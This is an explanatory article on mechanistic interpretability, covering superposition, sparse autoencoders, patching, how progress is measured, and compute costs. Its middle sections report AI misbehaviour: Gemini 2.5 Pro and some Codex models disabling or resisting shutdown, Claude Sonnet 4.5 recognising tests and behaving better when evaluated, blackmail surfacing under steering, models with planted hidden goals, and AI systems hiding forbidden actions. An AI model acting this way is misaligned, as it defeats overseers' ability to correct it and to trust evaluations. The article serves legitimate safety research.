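# What limits progress in mechanistic interpretability research

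## What interpretability research involves

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers (the weights) that turn an input into an output, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour or reach a practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. They describe the work as a cycle in which researchers take the network apart into components, propose what each component does and test the proposal. If it fails, they try other components or another description.

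Researchers can experiment on a neural network more easily than on a brain. As Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out, they can record every neuron in the network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. The difficulty is knowing which parts of the network to examine.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises step by step until the last layer predicts the next token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which teaches the subject to beginners, calls the list at a given layer and token an activation. The word can also mean a single number in the list.

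A neuron is a single unit in a network, with one activation for each piece of input. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found some that each become active when the picture contains a curved line at a particular angle. As they rotated the picture, one neuron's activation gradually fell and the activation of the neuron for the next angle rose.

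A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives past tense, character names and sentiment as examples. Each curve detector neuron corresponds to one feature, which is convenient but often untrue of other neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page), so a label for it would be useless. Olah and colleagues add that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 connections between meanings.

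Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and that the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network can still tell the two apart as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful.

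*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a toy model of how such storage could work. The network maps a list of features $x$ to a shorter list of neuron activations $h = Wx$, then computes an estimate of the original list, $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$, where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. As an illustration, three features can be stored in two neurons with $b$ set to zero and the features pointing in directions 120 degrees apart, $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. If the input contains only the first feature, at strength 1, the read-outs before ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If the input contains the first two features together, each at strength 1, the read-outs are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are recovered at half strength. In this example,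 overlap causes errors only when features occur together.

Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier, to test whether a network's activations contain information about a property. For past tense, a researcher would collect the activations $h$ for many sentences, label each sentence as past tense or not, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that $w \cdot h + c$ is positive for the past-tense ones. If the probe then works on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense. That information may still not affect what the network does, because probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, as Sharkey and colleagues warn.

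Researchers have to intervene on the network to show that it uses something. One such intervention is steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When they turned up a feature for addition, the model treated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as one that adds them, and answered 3.

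Activation patching is a more targeted method, which overwrites some activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and token with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes, the information is somewhere else. However, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish* (2026) shows mathematically that patching one place at a time cannot detect some interactions between places.

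A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable task. For example, the car neuron in InceptionV1 uses features from the previous layer to detect windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. Those features, the car neuron and the weights between them make up a circuit.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap among the neurons, researchers have to separate them, and older tools are poorly suited to this. A probe finds only a property that researchers thought to label. Standard statistical methods such as principal component analysis cannot return more directions than there are numbers in the activation, but under superposition a model represents more features than that. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition and found that single neurons still had several meanings, because a model can often predict better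 by representing several features ambiguously than by representing one clearly and ignoring the rest.

They settled on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, with one entry for each feature:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

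Its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Here $z_f$ is how strongly feature $f$ is present, $d_f$ is the direction that belongs to the feature, and $b$ is a fixed starting point, or bias. For a token in a sentence about San Francisco, the sum might contain a large amount of the Golden Gate Bridge direction, a little of a direction for tourist attractions, and zero for nearly everything else. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs to make the following quantity small on average:

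$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_f z_f \lVert d_f \rVert$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises each feature in use, with weight $\lambda$, which keeps most of $z$ at zero. It includes the length $\lVert d_f \rVert$ because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking every $z_f$ and lengthening every $d_f$ to match, without changing the reconstruction.

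Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, and focused on a set of 4,096 features. Templeton and colleagues extracted up to about 34 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token, and the reconstruction left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Most features checked in a smaller run did not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of them, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

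An autoencoder produces feature directions without labels. A person or another model has to look at the texts on which a feature is active, guess what the feature represents, and then test the guess.

### One project from start to finish

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a small English-language task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a speaker will continue with "Mary". They chose this task because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple procedure solves it: list the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

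Next they needed a model whose internals they could examine. They used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with public weights. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. Without access to a model's internals, a project may be impossible. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, and Templeton and colleagues could study its internals because they worked at Anthropic, which developed it.

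Wang and colleagues then built their data by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, so there was a real behaviour to explain. One head at a time, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with the one it made on a sentence with three unrelated names. Only a few heads near the end of the network mattered much. On average, the heads that helped put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers passed names through the heads' own weights. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then repeated the process, working backwards through the network to find what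 steered these heads towards Mary and away from John.

The finished explanation has 26 heads in seven groups. One unexpected group, the "backup" heads, normally does little but takes over the copying when researchers disable the usual heads. Seeing no effect after disabling a part therefore does not prove that the part was doing nothing.

To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues tested whether it performs the task on its own as well as the whole model does, whether it leaves out parts that the model uses, and whether it includes parts that do nothing. The circuit did much better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest of these tests, and it covers only attention heads, leaving the network's other layers mostly unexplained. They stated these gaps in the paper and published the code. However, Sharkey and colleagues observe that papers tend to present the final explanation and skip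 the rounds of guessing and testing that led to it, so published papers are a poor guide to how long a project took.

Machines now do a considerably larger share of this work. *Zoom In* drew on thousands of hours that people spent studying individual neurons, mostly in image networks. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from a language model automatically. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently did the same in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model. By 2025 some researchers were delegating whole experiments to research agents, which are language models with tools that plan, run and interpret experiments over many steps. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando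 (2026) built a system in which one agent proposes and tests competing explanations of a feature while another looks for new features.

### Inputs and bottlenecks

An interpretability project needs compute to run the model and train any autoencoders. Patching adds to the compute needed because each component tested usually takes another run. The project also needs access to a model, either through public weights or through a service such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs large open models on shared machines and lets outsiders intervene on their activations. It also needs methods and software, such as the libraries TransformerLens and NNsight.

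Researchers spend their time choosing questions, thinking up hypotheses and reading results. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy students with no background in machine learning. The students had little trouble posing questions but struggled to design experiments that would support a general conclusion. One student produced more graphs than there was time to look at.

Interpretability research also involves checking results. The best check is to compare an explanation with ground truth, a known right answer. Researchers can get ground truth by setting the weights of a small network by hand so that it carries out a known procedure, but nobody has it for a large trained model.

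The bottleneck is the input that would raise research output the most if it increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. It may not be the largest item in the budget. A laboratory may spend most of its money on compute and still gain almost nothing from 10% more compute.

Consider a hypothetical team with enough compute to run 40 experiments a week and enough staff time to design 10 and check 15. It completes 10. Design is the bottleneck, because 10% more design time would yield an eleventh experiment, while 10% more compute or checking time would add none. If software raised the number of designs to 40, the team would complete only 15 experiments, because it couldn't check more. Output would rise by 50% even though the number of designs had quadrupled, and any extra staff time should then go to checking. Real teams are more flexible. A researcher with a free afternoon can rewrite slow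 code to save compute, for example, so increasing any of several inputs can raise output.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in *You and Your Research Agent* that once AI agents were running experiments, human verification became the main limit on running more of them. The company calls the unreviewed results that pile up "validation debt".

Applying the marginal test to a real team also requires a measure of research output, and the number of completed experiments is a crude one. Even for the narrower question of whether an autoencoder was working, Bricken and colleagues spent quite some time looking for a single metric and found none satisfactory.

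## Choosing a measure of progress

Researchers can't identify what limits progress until they choose how to measure it. A bigger training run will help a team that counts the features it finds, but it may not help a team that wants to know why a model gave a dishonest answer. The field has no agreed measure, and each one in use misses something.

### Scores for autoencoders

The usual score for a sparse autoencoder is its reconstruction error at a given sparsity: how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals when only, say, 50 features may be active on each token. The score is popular because a computer can work it out in minutes. To see what the error costs the model, researchers put the rebuilt activations back into it and measure its loss, which is higher the worse it predicts the next token. They often report the result as "loss recovered":

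$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with rebuilt activations, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with every activation at that layer set to zero.

Setting a whole layer to zero damages a model so badly that almost any autoencoder looks good by comparison. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0, and it rises to 3.35 with the autoencoder inserted and to 10 with the layer set to zero. The loss recovered is 6.65 out of 7, or 95%. But if reducing the loss from 3.35 to 3.0 took ten times the training compute, inserting the autoencoder has cancelled out that tenfold increase.

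*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) made this conversion for the best autoencoders of the time. Inserting one at a single layer usually left the model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, agreed that comparing with zeros gives misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, agreed with the general point but warned that the conversion to compute is difficult, and said researchers don't know how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality.

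A good reconstruction can also consist of features that nobody can explain, so Gao proposed a second score for whether researchers can state when each feature is active. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata raises the more basic objection that researchers who design ever more sophisticated reconstruction objectives usually ignore the original network, which they could study directly. If that is right, a lower reconstruction error is progress only on an unnecessarily indirect approach.

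Counting features is simpler still, but researchers choose the length of the feature list before training starts. Templeton and colleagues found millions partly because they trained very large autoencoders. Larger autoencoders do pick up concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025. But the count doesn't show how many features remain to be found, or whether the model uses the ones on the list.

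### Scores for explanations

The natural score for a circuit is how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for on its own, and Wang and colleagues checked this for their circuit. Researchers can also measure this for a single feature. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported a preliminary result from Anthropic in *Circuits Updates*. The model they studied answered a set of multiple-choice questions with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% under what they call harm pressure. Steering one feature brought accuracy back to 93%, recovering 44.9 of the 51.9 points lost. By this measure the feature accounts for about 87% of the drop, although steering can undo an effect without reversing its cause.

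The score for a circuit depends heavily on how researchers disable the rest of the model. A common way is mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over many inputs. If they average over sentences from the task itself, the disabled parts still carry whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that somebody is giving something to somebody. The circuit can then use that information without computing it. Averaging over ordinary text removes this information and makes the test harder. Even a perfect score covers only one behaviour, on the kind of input the researchers tested.

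Benchmarks make such scores comparable. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025. One half tests methods for finding the circuit for a task, such as Wang and colleagues' task with Mary and John. A method scores well if the circuits it finds, at various sizes, reproduce what the model does. In the other half, researchers specify an intermediate value that the model should need, such as the carried one in an addition, and test methods for finding where the model stores it. A method scores well if replacing the contents of the part it found with those from another input changes the answer as a different carry would.

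MIB includes a network with a built-in circuit, which provides ground truth for that network. For ordinary language models, the second half of MIB scores methods against a human hypothesis about how each task works, so a method that discovered a mechanism nobody had thought of would get no credit for it. The tasks are also short and simple compared with what people now use models for.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, set a very different standard in January 2026 with AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters (weights). Some of them have to find the position of the second-largest number in a short list. The aim is to explain such a network completely. One test is whether the explanation lets someone estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by running it on random lists. The largest network that the Center considered more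 or less understood had 32 parameters, and a substantial effort to explain one with 432 had failed. This measure makes it hard for researchers to overestimate their understanding, but a full explanation of a 432-parameter network may be of little help with a language model, which has billions of parameters and does many things at once.

### The argument for proxy tasks

A proxy task has a measurable result and stands in for a goal that researchers cannot yet test directly. In AI safety, the goal usually concerns future systems, so researchers cannot yet run the decisive experiment. Google DeepMind calls the goal a "North Star" and considers a proxy good if succeeding at it would make you believe you were closer to the goal.

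The team gave up its aim of completely reverse-engineering networks, partly because models had changed. Models now show behaviour relevant to safety that earlier ones didn't, such as detecting tests or gaming the reward they receive in training. Researchers can also deliberately train a behaviour into a model, so that they can investigate a case where the answer is known.

The other reason was disappointment with the results, including the team's own. Autoencoders' errors showed no sign of going away. Models increasingly act by generating long stretches of text and calling outside tools, so an explanation has to cover more. Networks also compensate for disabled parts, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. The team still regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but wants to judge it by what it achieves on tasks.

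Its experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of this. The team spent most of 2024 on them, steadily reducing the reconstruction error at a given sparsity and confirming that the technique still worked on very large models. But it couldn't work out how useful a lower error was if it was still above zero. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda said of the first half of that year, "I honestly don't think I learned that much". Once the team asked what autoencoders could be used for, it found that they were good at turning up things nobody was looking for, but worse than simpler tools when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. It then made autoencoders a lower priority. This is one team's view in hindsight, though the team was criticising its own work.

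A proxy task doesn't have to be a narrow engineering problem. In one example that Google DeepMind cites, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it. In another, which the team supervised, researchers studied what a model learns from training to reason at length. They compared the trained model's predictions with the original model's, token by token. The big differences were mostly at the starts of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders. Given the word "Wait", the original model could continue fairly well.

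So perhaps the original model could already backtrack and had to learn when to do it. To test this, the researchers generated text with the original model and used the trained one only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. The team insists on results like this, which anyone can check without accepting any claims about features or circuits. It considers "steering with this vector increases blackmail" better evidence than a description of what a feature seems to represent.

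The team's other rule is to try simple methods first: rewording the prompt, steering, probes, and reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Researchers should build something more complicated only when these fail. Simple methods are faster to try, and on a large model every extra component adds settings to choose and places for bugs.

The team's example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut it down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought rather than studying its internals, and concluded that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This settled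 why Gemini had disabled the script, but the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind couldn't investigate those models because they are closed.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests, which measure how often a model behaves in ways its developers don't want. The rate had dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, so the tests were now measuring whether it could recognise a test.

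A team at Anthropic under Jack Lindsey corrected for this by steering. They took one prompt which told the model that it was in a test and another which told it that it was talking to a real user, and recorded the activations on each. The difference between the two gives a direction for evaluation awareness:

$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}$$

They then reran the alignment tests while subtracting this direction from the model's activations, replacing $h$ with $h - \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%.

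The project repaired a safety test that had stopped working, without anyone having to find a circuit or know much about how Sonnet 4.5 works. Measured by reconstruction error or number of features, it made no progress. The best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did not beat it despite the field's years of work on them.

The 8% figure is not the model's true rate of misalignment, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. The subtraction could also have caused the misalignment instead of revealing it, if the direction included something related to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone, so its silence about tests proves little. Researchers can't choose the vector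 that produces the most misbehaviour, because misbehaviour is what they are trying to measure. They can optimise how well the vector suppresses awareness, but they have to accept whatever misalignment rate results.

The project began with someone wondering what would happen if the model thought it was in real use, rather than with a proxy task. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of relying on them earlier. Google DeepMind thinks this approach suits a team with excellent judgement and early access to new models, where almost any direction may be productive. It advises most other researchers to set a time limit on open exploration (its own target is two weeks) and then look for a task that would confirm what they have found.

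### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that is likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

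One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how they reach their answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that AI systems have now done things that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

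These reasons support the turn to practical work, but they complicate the rule of trying simple methods first. Google DeepMind solved the Gemini case by reading the chain of thought, which works only while a model writes its reasons down. If models write down less, researchers will have to turn to their internals sooner. Investigating real incidents also brings back the problem of measurement. When a model has attacked someone's computer, researchers have no known answer to check their explanation against, as they would if they had planted a goal in the model themselves.

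### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), published four days after Google DeepMind's post, defended the older aim. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message reveals a little, and together they can mislead, whereas a proper debugger can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Researchers who know why a method works have some chance of foreseeing the failure. This objection applies to the Sonnet 4.5 vector, which worked, although nobody can say from first principles whether the same trick will work on a later model.

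Gao disputes that the ambitious programme lacks feedback. Researchers could test a feature by writing down when it should be active, replacing its real activations with the ones the description predicts, and checking whether the model still performs as well. They could test a circuit by causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones and make them stricter over time. But they have an incentive not to make them stricter, since the same progress then looks less impressive in a paper.

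There has been progress by this standard. The 26 attention heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. Gao reports that colleagues at OpenAI can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that these circuits pass the harder form of mean ablation, which uses averages over general text. A researcher can often understand one fully in a day. But Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the OpenAI researchers trained new models to have simple circuits, whereas Wang and colleagues had to take GPT-2 small as it was. Gao hopes that the approach could lead to an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, the first GPT model, and that studying it would help with the next.

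One reader replied to Gao that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a perfect answer to a single question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The reader asked why the aim should be called ambitious if it is only to give more reliable answers. Another reader argued that practical methods are limited because when developers train a model against a warning signal from its internals, they also reward it for hiding whatever set off the signal. Someone who understood the cause could fix the cause instead.

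The comments on Google DeepMind's post raise a broader worry, that planning research around its expected impact drives people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for, least of all within ten years. The team concedes that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. Its argument against adding another researcher to curiosity-driven work is that many researchers prefer such work anyway, so there is probably too much of it already. This argument is weaker because the team also finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. The argument also depends on the team giving special weight to the possibility that AI as capable as people at most tasks will arrive within two to five years. Someone who expected it much later would have less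 reason to hurry.

### Over-optimised proxies

Proxy tasks tend to become worse measures of progress once people optimise for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". The detector would score very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss a model that deceived people more carefully.

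The hidden-goal experiment had a problem of this sort. Researchers could search a dataset containing a small share of suspicious documents, which had taught the model its goal. Some successful solutions therefore amounted to a clever document search, which Google DeepMind doubts would work on a real case.

The team says researchers should regularly look for flaws in their own proxies. They should ask how someone could do well on the task without advancing the goal, test on different data, and change the task when it no longer tracks what they care about. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the post, finds this advice too vague. The review asks who should do this, when, and how, and points out that a proxy can gradually stop tracking its goal without anyone noticing.

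The objection is sound, but it applies at least as strongly to the alternatives. Reconstruction error was also a proxy, and researchers optimised it for months without a clear idea of what it stood for. Researchers who state their goal can at least argue about whether the task still fits it. New test data will expose some failures, but others will stay hidden until the future systems exist.

### Which input looks scarce

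Each measure makes a different input look like the bottleneck. The claims below are inferences from how the measures work, and nobody has tested them directly.

| Measure | Input likely to look scarce | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Compute | A larger autoencoder lowers the error with little extra thought |
| Number of features | Compute, or staff time if people check the labels | Training produces features much faster than people can read about them |
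| Behaviour that a circuit accounts for | Researchers' time | Each new behaviour needs its own hypotheses and tests |
| MIB | Better methods | The models and tasks are public and fixed |
| AlgZoo | Ideas | The networks are small enough for a laptop |
| Proxy tasks | Suitable models, and people to design and check the tasks | The behaviour has to exist before anyone can study it |

The resource that limits a team can depend on how the team measures progress. A team might have to choose between doubling its compute and paying a researcher for two months to build a model with a hidden goal. Doubling the compute would cut its autoencoder's reconstruction error from 0.30 to 0.25, while the researcher's work wouldn't change the error, so by that measure the team is short of compute. But if the same team measures progress by how often it can discover a hidden goal, it is short of staff time, because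 it can't run the test until someone builds the model, and extra compute won't help.

If every technique scores zero on the strictest of Gao's tests, a little more compute or staff time will most likely leave the score at zero, so no input appears to limit progress. Such a measure may describe the final goal very well, but it can't help decide how to spend next year's budget.

The Sonnet 4.5 project needed only two prompts to find its steering vector, so that step took very little compute. But the project also needed a model that recognised tests, which according to Nanda wasn't available even a year earlier, and access to that model's activations before release. An outside group without that access could not have done it, even with ten times the compute.

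## Working out the compute and model access a project needs

A team can estimate most of the compute a project needs before running anything. Running a language model once on an input, known as a forward pass, takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A backward pass computes how sensitive the output is to every number inside the network, and takes about twice as many operations. Most interpretability experiments consist of these passes, and some also involve training a second network.

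For illustration, the worked examples below assume a GPU (the kind of processor that runs most AI models) that performs $10^{14}$ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. Real speeds and prices can easily differ from these by a factor of three, but the compute the experiments need varies by factors of thousands or millions.

### Patching

The compute needed for patching depends on how many places researchers test. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) counted about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, the model that Wang and colleagues studied. Each connection runs from one component's output to a later component's input. The model has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers (the layers that contain its neurons), but each can take input from every earlier component, and each head has three inputs.

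Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each connection's activation with one from a prompt where the task doesn't arise, and removes the connection if the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold. One task used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a later year. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. Each test takes a forward pass, and the tests are hard to run in parallel because every removal changes the network for the next test.

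Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with an estimate. One forward pass records every activation on the original prompt, and a second records them on the altered prompt. A backward pass then gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the output score $L$ changes as each activation changes. The estimated effect of patching a connection is the change in its activation multiplied by that rate:

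$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{altered}} - e_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

If an activation goes up by 2 and the score rises by 0.3 per unit, the estimate is 0.6. The same three passes give an estimate for every connection. If a forward pass costs $F$, the backward pass costs about $2F$, so for GPT-2 small the saving is

$$\frac{32{,}000\,F}{2F + 2F} = 8{,}000 \text{ times.}$$

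The saving grows with the model because the number of connections rises roughly with the square of the number of components. A hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads in each layer would have about 40 million connections by the same count. With prompts of 20 tokens, a forward pass takes $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ operations, so testing every connection on 100 pairs of prompts would take the GPU three and a half years, compared with 11 seconds for the gradient method.

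Testing every connection in GPT-2 small on 100 pairs should take under three minutes, based on the operation count. But Syed and colleagues left this test out of their comparison on that model because it was too computationally demanding. The actual time can be much longer than the estimate because short runs on a small model leave most of a GPU idle.

The estimates are rough, but they can still rank the important connections near the top. On a small model that completes documentation for computer code, Syed and colleagues found that the estimated effects matched the measured ones only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. A gradient describes the effect of a small change to an activation, and patching can make a large one. Yet across three tasks, ranking connections by these estimates was better overall than ACDC at recovering the circuits that people had found.

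Syed and colleagues therefore recommend using the gradient method to make a shortlist and then running ACDC on what remains. If the shortlist has 1,000 connections, the whole search takes about 1,000 forward passes instead of 32,000. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 review, describes a later refinement that combines gradients from several points between the two activations to make the circuits more faithful. It needs a few more passes, but still only a tiny fraction of the number a full search takes. Researchers also need a different output score for the gradient step, because ACDC's usual score measures the distance from the original model's predictions. That distance is at its minimum before anyone patches anything, so its gradient is zero and every estimate would be zero too.

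### Training a sparse autoencoder

Let $d$ be the length of the activation and $m$ the number of features. The encoder multiplies the activation by a table of $d \times m$ weights, with one multiplication and one addition for each, which makes $2dm$ operations per token. The decoder does the same in reverse. The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the two together:

$$2dm + 2dm + 8dm = 12\,dm$$

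Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about 9 billion parameters, has activations of length $d = 3{,}584$. For an autoencoder with $m = 131{,}072$ features, the cost per token is

$$12 \times 3{,}584 \times 131{,}072 \approx 5.6 \times 10^{9}.$$

Over 8 billion tokens this comes to $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or about five days on the GPU.

These sizes come from *Gemma Scope*, in which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders throughout Gemma 2 2B and 9B and made the autoencoders public. They report that eight of Google's TPU v3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds, at 50.8% of the chips' maximum speed. Google rates each chip at 123 trillion operations a second, so a batch took about $2.25 \times 10^{13}$ operations. The formula gives $2.31 \times 10^{13}$, which is within 3% of that figure.

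A team can use less compute than the formula estimates. Usually no more than a few hundred features are active on a token, so software that skips the inactive ones can avoid nearly all of the decoder's computation and much of the backward pass. The encoder still has to compute every feature to determine which are active.

The team also has to produce the activations. A forward pass through Gemma 2 9B takes about $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ operations per token, three times as many as training the autoencoder on that token. A team training a single autoencoder therefore uses most of its compute to run the model being studied. But the same forward pass yields activations for every layer, so a team that saves them has to run it only once.

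Lieberum and colleagues collected activations at three sites in each of the model's 42 layers: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP layer, and the running total that each layer adds to. Training an autoencoder of this size for each of the 126 sites would take about $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Running the model once to collect activations for all of them adds 2.5% to that, while running it separately for each autoencoder would roughly quadruple the total.

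| Experiment (illustrative) | Operations | Time on one GPU | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient patching, 70-billion-parameter model, 100 pairs of prompts | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 11 seconds | 1 cent |
| Testing every connection in the same model | $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ | 3.5 years | $93,000 |
| One autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, including activations | $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ | 22 days | $1,600 |
| Autoencoders for all 126 places, with saved activations | $5.8 \times 10^{21}$ | 1.8 years | $49,000 |

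Saving activations takes a lot of disk space. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes) for 8 billion tokens at a single site in Gemma 2 9B. They calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating it once. Saved activations also let them retrain an autoencoder whenever they wanted to try another setting.

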